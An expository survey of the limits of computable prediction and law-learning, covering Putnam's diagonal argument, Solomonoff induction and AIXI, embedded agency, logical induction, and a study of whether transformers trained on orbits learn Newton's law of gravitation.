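| whichever bit has been more common so far, or 1 if there is a tie | 01010101… |
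| the same as two places back (1 for the first two bits) | 00110011… |
| the same as four places back (1 for the first four bits) | 00001111… |

Each predictor gets every bit of the sequence in its own row wrong. Yet the sequences are simple, and each of the lower two predictors correctly predicts the sequence in the row above it after a few bits.

The defeating sequence is always computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each output. This program is longer than the predictor by a fixed number of bits, and the only time it adds is the time it takes to flip each bit. A new predictor that contained the old one and flipped its predictions would get the whole sequence right, but the same construction would produce a sequence that defeats the new predictor.

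Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice avoids the problem. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that still agrees with the data, so if someone proposes a true computable hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this only moves the problem to where the hypotheses come from. If a computer generates them, the combined system is a computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it. If the supply includes every computable hypothesis, no computer can generate it. Carnap's methods would do equally well if they were given the same supply of hypotheses. In Sterkenburg's view, Putnam found a limit on every computable method, not only Carnap's.

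Solomonoff's method meets the condition about detecting patterns but fails the one about computability. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous around 1970, based it on weights that a computer can approach from below. Sterkenburg shows that this doesn't help, because the predictions calculated from those weights can't be approached in the same way, and a version of Putnam's construction applies again. Anyone using the method must also decide when to stop computing and predict. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is a computable predictor, which some sequence will defeat.

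### How complex a good predictor must be

A more modest goal is to predict every sequence that has a short program. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor that eventually masters every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. The sequence built to defeat a predictor has a program only slightly longer than the predictor. If that program had n bits or fewer, the predictor would master the sequence, which is a contradiction.

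Random choices don't help the predictor much. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 and then write the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also showed that, given unlimited time, a predictor of about n bits can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It stores the number of such programs that keep producing output forever. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough bits, then uses one that agrees with the data to predict the next bit. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. However, no general procedure can calculate the stored number. For large enough n, no one can even prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences. Legg estimates that this limit begins at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of mathematics.

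These results are about learning every sequence of a given complexity. A short predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for repetition will learn any repeating pattern, even if one cycle is a million random bits long.

More encouragingly, Legg also showed that one short, fixed predictor eventually masters every sequence whose first n bits a computer can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After n observations, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program on its list whose output matches the observations. It can therefore fail only on sequences that take an astronomical time to generate. The predictor's own running time is also astronomical, at about 5 × 10³⁰ steps for one prediction after 50 observations.

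### Identifying laws in the limit

Putnam and Legg studied how to predict the next observation. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a machine can identify the law itself. In his setting, the machine receives the values of a function one after another and proposes a program after each. It identifies the function in the limit if, from some point on, it always proposes the same correct program. The machine doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point, and scientists usually don't know when they have found a correct law either.

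Lenore and Manuel Blum connected this setting to science in 1975. They imagined a physicist whose data are descriptions of experiments paired with their results, and they took the law to be an algorithm that calculates the result from the description. *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) develops this view. The view also covers quantum mechanics, because quantum theory provides an algorithm for the pattern that many particles form, even though it doesn't predict where a single particle will land.

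Case credits Gold and the Blums with the theorem that a machine can identify every polynomial-time function in the limit. The machine works through a list of all programs with built-in polynomial time limits and proposes the first one that agrees with the data so far. Every check finishes because the programs have time limits. Each wrong program listed before the first correct one eventually disagrees with the data, and the correct one never does, so the machine eventually settles on it.

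Gold also proved that no machine can identify every computable function. To defeat a given machine, we give it zeros until its current program predicts another zero, then give it a 1, and repeat. A machine that could identify them all would eventually predict another zero each time, because continuing with zeros forever would also give a computable sequence. The process therefore never stalls, and it produces a computable sequence on which the machine's proposals are wrong infinitely often.

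Identification in the limit is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how long the search takes. A cipher with a fixed key runs in polynomial time, so Gold's machine will eventually identify it. But if the key is 128 bits long, the cipher's program may come after more than 10³⁸ others on the list.

Case's paper also reports that, without a time limit, a machine whose final program may be wrong about one observation can learn classes of laws that no machine can learn if its final program must be entirely correct. Each additional error allowed makes more classes learnable. In the proof, the errors are experiments for which the final program runs forever without giving a prediction. An observer can't detect such an error by waiting, since the program might still produce an answer.

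Sometimes a learner does better by proposing a law that contradicts data it already has. One class contains every law that takes only finitely many different values, the largest of which is the code number of a program for that law. A machine can learn every law in this class by always proposing the program whose code number is the largest value it has seen so far. Until the true maximum appears, its proposals may conflict with earlier observations. Case reports a proof that no machine can learn the whole class if its proposals never contradict its data.

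### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

Case insists that a law must provide its predictions through an algorithm, because otherwise nobody could obtain them. Even so, a theory can be tested when its predictions are uncomputable, as Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*.

A computer can test some theories even though it cannot derive all their predictions. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and a theory predicts that the nth reading on some instrument will be the number of steps program n runs before stopping, or 0 if it never stops. No computer can derive all these predictions, because that would solve Turing's halting problem. But a computer can check the readings. If the reading for a program is 57, the computer runs the program for 57 steps and rejects the theory unless the program stops exactly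 then. If the reading is 0, it keeps running the program in the background and rejects the theory if the program ever stops. This procedure eventually rejects the theory if it is false and never rejects it if it is true.

This test wouldn't work if the instrument reported only "stops" or "never stops", because the computer could wait forever for a program that the instrument had wrongly reported as stopping. Kelly and Schulte proved that this limit is general. If a theory makes one definite prediction for every reading, and each reading has only finitely many possible values, then a computer that can refute the theory whenever it is false can also derive its predictions. To predict a reading, the computer applies the test to every possible future record until the only records not rejected have the same value for that reading. That value is the prediction.

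Kelly and Schulte's theory is much further from being computable than the example, since no formula of arithmetic can define its predictions. Each reading contains the truth value of a mathematical statement and a number that helps to check it. Their simple test may need later readings to detect that earlier ones contradict the theory. But someone who follows the Bayesian rules of probability exactly must give the theory a probability of zero as soon as the data contradict it, so no computable Bayesian method can match the test on every possible record.

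The result probably has little direct use in a laboratory. A digital meter with a fixed number of digits has finitely many possible readings, and Kelly and Schulte ask whether any theory of real scientific interest has the property they found. But testing a law without calculating everything it predicts is already useful in physics. For example, Bakshi and colleagues' learner checks a proposed Hamiltonian against a relation between measured averages without computing the partition function.

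### The price of computable substitutes

In 1973 Levin also published a practical-looking replacement for searching through all programs without a time limit. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a program that reproduces some data. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time. If a program of that length finds and checks a solution in time T, the search finds one in about 2ᴸ × T. No other method is faster by more than a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The table shows how long the search takes when the successful program needs only a microsecond.

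| Length of the successful program | Factor 2ᴸ | Time for Levin's search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action by choosing whichever action has the highest expected reward. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only decision programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. It accepts a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates its future reward. For each decision, it runs all the accepted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. In this sense, it does at least as well as any program it accepts. But each decision takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ, and for l = 100, 2ˡ is again about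 10³⁰.

An approximation that takes less computation can be extremely accurate on average and still fail badly under a particular law. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves this by changing the ideal predictions only after certain beginnings of a sequence. These beginnings are very unlikely under the weighted mixture of all programs, so mistakes after them hardly affect the mixture's average error, but one particular law is certain to produce them. If that law is 100 bits long, such a beginning can have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ in the mixture. Replacing the next ten billion predictions with coin tosses then adds only about 10⁻²⁰ bits to the average error, but an observer in a world with that law would get ten billion predictions in a row that are no better than chance.

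This is a worst case, and a useful approximation may make its errors on laws that are unlikely to hold, but its designer can know this only with some idea of which laws are likely. Sterkenburg draws a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method succeeds in all circumstances. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is too vague to help, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language. A designer does better to ask which assumptions a learner makes and where they hold.

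### Does the physical world work against its observers?

Putnam proved that for every computable predictor there is a law that defeats it. He did not prove that a single law defeats every predictor, and no computable law could, because a program that runs the law predicts it perfectly. A physical world has one set of laws, which don't change when an observer adopts a better method. For example, an observer who predicts light or dark for the next twelve hours based on which has been more common so far could be wrong every time, because day and night alternate. Once the observer notices the cycle, they can predict it correctly from then on.

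The complexity that Legg's theorem requires is also modest. If the laws of physics fit into 10,000 bits, a predictor that masters every law up to that length needs little more than 10,000 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes. Carnap made a related point in reply to Putnam, whose example was a law under which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of immediately preceding ones. A learner could fill in a table for such a law, as it could for a cellular automaton.

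One objection is that what an observer sees depends on the initial condition and the location of its sensors as well as on the laws of physics. Cole argues in *paradigms for computation* that this extra information may make the observer's sequence complex even if physics is simple. The extra information need not defeat a short predictor if the predictor can learn it from the data and it stays relevant. For example, a short predictor can learn a pattern of a million random bits and then predict each repeat. But if the sensors keep picking up new details, as in chaotic weather, even a good predictor may only be able to give probabilities.

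Time remains the main difficulty. Legg's slow predictor would eventually master any physical process that stays within its time limit, and Legg notes that a designer could raise that limit to any computable function. But any predictor fast enough to use has a defeating sequence that is just as fast to generate. To produce that sequence deliberately, something must run the predictor, or a good imitation of it, and do the opposite of what it predicts. Pendulums and magnets don't do this, but people sometimes do, as when malware authors test a program against a virus scanner and alter it until the scanner lets it through. Case expects self-referential examples to occur naturally too, and mentions human social life, where people model one another. Mathematicians likewise first proved that arithmetic contains unprovable truths with an artificial self-referring sentence, and later found more natural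 examples.

In a world that doesn't respond to its observers, pseudorandomness is a more serious obstacle to learning than Putnam's construction, because a single pseudorandom generator can defeat every efficient predictor without containing a copy of any of them. Unlike Putnam's theorem, however, this result depends on unproven assumptions.

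## An agent inside the world it models

Putnam's predictor watches its sequence from outside, but a real observer is part of the world it observes. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head." If an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and its world contains only that memory and a lamp that is on or off, the world has 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible states and the memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent therefore can't record the exact state of its world in every case, whatever code it uses. Adding memory doesn't help, because the added memory is also part of the world.

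The agent can still store the law. If the law is that the lamp switches on or off at every step, a few bits are enough to encode it.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict the observations best. The usual guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true world is on the list. An embedded agent can't satisfy this assumption if each hypothesis has to be an exact model of the whole world. Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, the reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match frequencies, and it may be badly mistaken about averages, hidden quantities and causes.

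A reasoner's beliefs can swing between hypotheses when all of them are wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one of the wrong hypotheses odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. Eventually the odds reverse, and the reasoner becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis.

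Its predictions are never much worse than those of the better hypothesis, for the same reason that a mixture of 1,024 predictors does almost as well as the best of them. The same is true of AIXI's predictions, but the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

### Questions that no device can answer

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, studies the limits on an observer inside a universe without assuming anything about the universe's laws. His basic object is an inference device, which is anything that someone can set up in different ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer, such as a person, a telescope or a computer. He describes the device with two functions, X and Y, defined for every history that the laws allow. X gives the device's setup, including the question someone has asked it, and Y gives its answer.

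A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history that contains that setup. Here is Wolpert's smallest example, with the sky at noon as the quantity:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
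| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is it clear?" in both histories where that setup occurs. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Is it cloudy?" in the one history where that setup occurs. The device therefore infers the sky, although setup 2 works only because the sky is always clear when someone chooses it. The definition counts even accidental success as inference, which makes a proof that a device fails stronger.

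The device cannot correctly answer the question of whether its own answer will be "no". To be correct, it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no", which no setup can achieve. Every device therefore has at least one quantity it can't infer. This holds even if the universe is finite and has no chaos, the device has unlimited computing power, and someone has programmed the right answer into the computer it uses.

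Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. The theorem rules out such an intellect if it is part of the universe. Someone could ask it in the morning whether the universe at noon will be in one of the states that follow from its answering no, and either answer would be wrong. A second intellect could answer that question about the first, but the two together also count as a device, so there is a question they cannot answer correctly.

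Wolpert's second theorem is that two independent devices can't infer each other. Devices are independent if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Call the devices Alice and Bob, and suppose each could infer the other. Then Bob has a setup that correctly answers "Is Alice answering yes?", and in that setup his answer always matches hers. Alice has a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob answering no?", and in that setup her answer is always the opposite of his. Since the devices are independent, some history contains both setups, and in that history the two answers would have to both match and differ. One device may still infer the other. In any group of mutually independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

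These theorems show that some questions can't be answered, but they don't rule out learning the laws. The first proof uses a question about the device's own answer. Whether a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive in the Game of Life doesn't depend on anyone's answer, so an observer in the grid could still learn the rule by watching such cells.

A forecast can still be correct when it affects what it forecasts. Suppose that announcing that x cars will cross a bridge tomorrow leads 9,000 − x/2 drivers to cross it. A forecast of 6,000 then comes true. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction can't account for its own effects, because engineers routinely design control systems that do so. The bridge has a correct forecast because the number of drivers changes gradually with the number announced. No forecast can be correct if the outcome is yes or no and is always the opposite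 of what was announced.

### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that under certain conditions a universe can contain a complete simulation of itself. The pessimistic argument about bounded reasoners relied on the assumption that nothing inside a world can simulate all of it. One reason to believe this assumption is that the simulated world would contain a computer running its own simulation, which would contain another such computer, and so on without end.

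The proof divides a universe into a computer and its environment. It assumes that some program could calculate how the universe evolves, and that the computer can run any program, with memory that grows as needed. Then for any time t, there is a program that takes the environment's starting state and eventually outputs the state of the whole universe at time t, including the computer's own. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own complete text as data. It can therefore calculate what a computer loaded with that text will be doing at time t, without an endless chain of computers simulating computers.

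The output always arrives after time t. If the computer finished by then, its memory at time t would have to contain a description of the environment and of that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

Wolpert also describes ways of meeting the definition that are close to cheating. For example, a universe might consist of a computer and a lamp that alternates between on and off at every step. The computer notes that the lamp is on at the start, then only counts to 1,000. Its memory then contains just the note and the count, which are easy to write down. The computer next works out that the lamp was on at step 1,000 and adds this to its memory, which now describes the entire universe as it was at that step.

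A simulation of this kind reconstructs the past and can't forecast the whole universe. It also requires that someone give the computer the exact starting state of everything around it, and that the computer's memory be able to grow while the environment stays the same size. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and notes that cosmology might prevent it from containing such a computer. Where the conditions do hold, the premise that nothing can simulate its own world is false unless it means simulating the world in advance.

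### An agent built from cells

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent run by the world it inhabits. That world is computationally universal and follows the same local rule everywhere, like the Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite region, in which some cells receive input, some produce output and the rest hold its internal state.

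An agent's size limits what it can do. An agent with 40 internal cells of two values each has about a trillion states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within about a trillion steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer cycle. It also can't observe details smaller than its parts, and one step of the agent may take many steps of the world.

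Lewandowski and colleagues want to measure how well such an agent keeps adapting. They define its interactivity as

K(future) − K(future | past).

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can also read the agent's past inputs and outputs. The agent's score is the first length minus the second. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low because a short program can produce its behaviour without reading the past. One that outputs coin flips scores low because reading the past doesn't shorten the program. One that is about to repeat a random million-bit pattern from its past scores about a million. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity and can't exceed it by more than a constant.

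They also proved that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definitions. In the proof about agents made of cells, an agent counts as learning until its internal state stops changing, so by that definition even a clock learns. For neural networks, the score is how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so it falls to zero once the predictor stops changing. An agent with a different goal could stop learning about the law once it knew the rule of Life, though it would still have to keep track of the grid.

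In the experiments, the agent had no outside world and received only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One part, the predictor, learned to forecast the agent's coming actions. The other, a neural network, learned to choose actions that a frozen copy of the predictor would get wrong but a copy still learning would get right. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, with ReLU networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. This extra step normally lets a network represent far more.

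The linear network kept its score up by producing a wave that changed gradually over time, while the ReLU network's score collapsed as its actions lost any predictable structure. Adding layers raised the linear network's score substantially, but widening them helped only slightly. The networks had at most four layers, and the training method tends to become unstable as networks get deeper, which could explain part of the difference. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear network.

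### AIXI as part of its world

The theory of AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the program that chooses AIXI's actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to embed AIXI in its environment. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's mixture of all programs to predict a single sequence containing both its actions and its observations.

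They test the mixture on a simple world where the odd bits are the agent's actions, the even bits are its observations, and each observation repeats the action before it. Joint AIXI's choices aren't computable, so the sequence may not match any program in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible actions. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the next observation repeating the last action doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations falls to zero.

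The failure comes from a technicality in Solomonoff's mixture, which always reserves some probability for the sequence ending because some programs print a few bits and then stop. If we remove that share and rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one, the mixture does learn the rule. The rescaled version learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing observations whatever actions are taken. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the original failure.

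Other agents make realizability harder to achieve. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. Giving a player a larger list of hypotheses doesn't immediately help, because it changes that player's best strategy, and the opponent's list may not include the new strategy. Game theorists use the term "grain of truth" for the requirement that each player give some probability to the other's true strategy.

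Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with the reflective oracle, an imaginary source of answers about programs that can consult it. A program can ask whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half and then do the opposite of what the answer implies, which would make either a definite yes or a definite no false. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it says yes half the time and no half the time, the program does print 1 with probability one half. As with the bridge forecast, a consistent value exists, and here it is a probability.

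In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses for a player who is unsure which strategy in the class an opponent is using. When players with this kind of uncertainty repeat a known game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game can still reach this result by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

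In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper proves the existence of a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and shows that its forecasts converge to the truth in all of them. Such an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy of itself will do, which can lead two copies to cooperate where standard game theory recommends betrayal. The construction limits how often a program may consult its oracle, so these agents plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan without this limit, but their oracle arbitrarily divides up the probability of programs that never finish.

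None of this gives a limited agent a usable method. Wyeth and colleagues' strategies are limit-computable, meaning a computer can approximate them more and more closely but can't tell how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited computing power the serious weakness of AIXI with a reflective oracle.

### Laws that cover only some observations

Another approach is to let a hypothesis predict only some of the observations. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, but the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to model. An ordinary Bayesian can't use the repetition rule alone as a hypothesis, because Bayesian hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

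This can make the reasoner reject a rule that is never wrong. Suppose the first hypothesis combines the rule with fair coin flips for the odd bits, and the second gives every bit a 95 per cent chance of being 1. If 95 of the first 100 pairs are 11 and five are 00, this sequence is about seven trillion times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, because the first predicts the odd bits poorly. The reasoner then predicts 1 for every even bit and gets it wrong in each 00 pair, although the rule would have predicted it correctly.

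A better method judges each law only where it makes a prediction. Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire and two colleagues published one in 1997. Simplified for laws without chance, it works as follows:

1. Give all the candidate laws equal weight, adding up to one.
2. At each bit, let the laws that make a prediction vote according to their weights.
3. Remove the laws that were wrong and share their weight among those that voted correctly, in proportion to the weights they already had.

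If the vote is wrong on a bit that the true law predicts, at least half of the voting weight was on the wrong prediction, so the true law's weight at least doubles. With 1,024 candidates, that weight starts at 1/1,024 and can double at most ten times. The learner therefore makes at most ten mistakes on the even bits, whatever the odd bits are. It needs up to 1,024 checks per bit, which is easy, but the number of checks doubles with each bit added to the length of the laws.

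Vanessa Kosoy's incomplete models, introduced in 2017, extend the idea to laws that involve chance. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions, such as all those under which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Kosoy described a forecaster that works with any list of such models, even an infinite one. If the world satisfies one of the models, the forecasts are guaranteed to satisfy it too, but only in the long run.

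Starting in 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this into a theory of action called infra-Bayesianism. When a model allows several probability distributions, the agent chooses the plan with the best expected result under the worst of them. Suppose it can bet a dollar at even odds on each of 100 bits. Once it has learned the rule, it bets on the 50 even-numbered bits, wins 50 dollars and doesn't bet on the odd-numbered ones. In general, if one of its models is true and early mistakes can be repaired, the agent should eventually do about as well as the best plan could guarantee under that model.

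The obvious criticism is that planning for the worst case is too cautious. If 95 per cent of the odd bits are 1s, the agent gives up an average of 90 cents on each odd bit. It can avoid this loss if its list includes a model that also covers the odd bits, so it is cautious only about what it hasn't learned. Computation is a bigger difficulty, because infra-Bayesian planning is in general at least as hard as ordinary planning, which is the special case where the set contains a single distribution. In 2024 Kosoy proved explicit limits on how much reward a learner loses in some simple cases that resemble choosing between slot machines.

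Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to embedded agents, had a stranger drawback in its original form. Its agents could never prefer that a computation not run, even if it was a detailed simulation of someone in pain.

### Predicting the results of computations

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent may know the true physics and the initial condition and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Standard theories of rational belief rule this out, because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. In Wolpert's example, these theories imply that someone who hears the product of two huge primes already knows the primes.

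No computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so every computable starting point is wrong somewhere. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if a reasoner treats mathematical facts like any other unknowns, and updates their probabilities as it finds proofs, its beliefs can swing wildly.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard that a computer can meet. It uses an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement proves true, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The traders are all the betting strategies that run in polynomial time. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

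Suppose a program takes 2ⁿ steps on input n and always returns an even number, though the reasoner has no general proof of this. On day n, the reasoner has to price the statement that the result for input n is even. If it kept the price at 60 cents, a trader who bought a new share each time the last one paid out would gain 40 cents each time, without limit. The price must therefore approach one dollar, and it does so long before the calculations finish. On day 100 the calculation would take about 10³⁰ steps, but by then the reasoner might already be almost certain that the result is even.

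If the traders can't find a pattern, the price approaches the long-run frequency. For example, the 2ⁿth cell in Rule 30's centre column may look like a coin flip to every trader, and then the price of "this cell is 1" approaches 50 cents. A logical inductor can also handle statements about its own prices. The price of "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle settles on a probability of one half.

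Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. Each day it includes more traders. It calculates what they could win or lose under every consistent combination of true and false for the statements they have bet on, and 100 unrelated statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm then searches for prices that leave the traders no profitable bet.

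The guarantee also does little to constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor. A reasoner with a deadline needs to know how soon its beliefs will become reliable, and the theory provides no general way to work that out.

Good predictions are not always enough for good decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five- or ten-dollar bill and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would bring nothing, and takes the five. The statement is true in the logical sense, because the agent doesn't take the ten and a false premise implies anything. A market has a similar weakness. A bet on what would happen if the agent took the ten is settled only if the agent takes it, so if it never does, no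 trader can profit by correcting a wrong price.

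## Neural networks trained on orbits: prediction without the law

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' learner knows a quantum system's law exactly but can't predict what the system will do. It is also possible to predict a system without knowing its law. A learned weather model forecasts hurricanes without the equations of motion in its program, and astronomers could predict the planets' motions decades before anyone had a law of gravity. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted orbits very accurately but didn't apply to falling stones. Newton's law applied to both, and Kepler's ellipses followed from it.

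*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits, which Kepler's laws can do, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation, which explains them.

### An accurate predictor of orbits

The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, taken either weekly or every six months. Each coordinate was rounded to one of 7,000 bins about 2.1 million kilometres wide. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, learned to predict the next bin.

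In solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a few examples of a new task. How the network extends those examples to new cases shows which patterns it already relies on. A network that represented planets by their masses, relative positions and velocities, as Newton's mechanics does, should easily learn simple functions of those quantities. The researchers tried 100 such functions, with 100 examples of each. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same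 state.

They also tested force directly. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at one per cent of the points on our own planets' orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression to its answers. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of predictions:

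| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's formula from this learner's answers in all five samples.

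The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network follows. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and getting a different one each time suggests that no single short formula fits the network's answers. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for particular tasks.

Their tests on the board game Othello suggest that such rules may preserve roughly as much information as the original task requires. They trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

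### What the orbit test leaves open

The original task did not require the network to calculate a force. Ellipses fully describe the orbits of planets that don't attract one another, so the network succeeded by the PAC standard. It resembles the learner who saw only small swings of a pendulum and used θ in place of sin θ. The law could be derived from the data, since Newton proved that a planet orbiting in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus must be subject to an inverse-square force. But if ellipses already give the right answer, deriving the law would not improve the predictions of a network trained only to predict positions.

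The comparison with the simple learner was also somewhat unfair because only the simple learner was given the planet's mass. The network couldn't infer it from the positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, but the law they recovered, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. In the test on our own planets, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. Hidden masses therefore can't explain all the failures.

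In a small test, three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but weren't told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

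Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. An untrained network treats the bins as unrelated symbols, with bin 3,500 no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so it must learn from examples which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined Vafa and colleagues' trained network with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that tracks a chosen quantity. The best weighted sum of the numbers representing each bin accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates. Calculating 1/r² from such imprecise coordinates would be difficult, although the network's accurate predictions suggest that it also stores positions in some less direct form.

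More bins make the map harder to learn. Liu and colleagues measured this trend in a simpler test with sine waves, and it implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They therefore gave new networks ordinary decimal coordinates, but now when a network used its own predictions as input, small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than the best networks that used bins.

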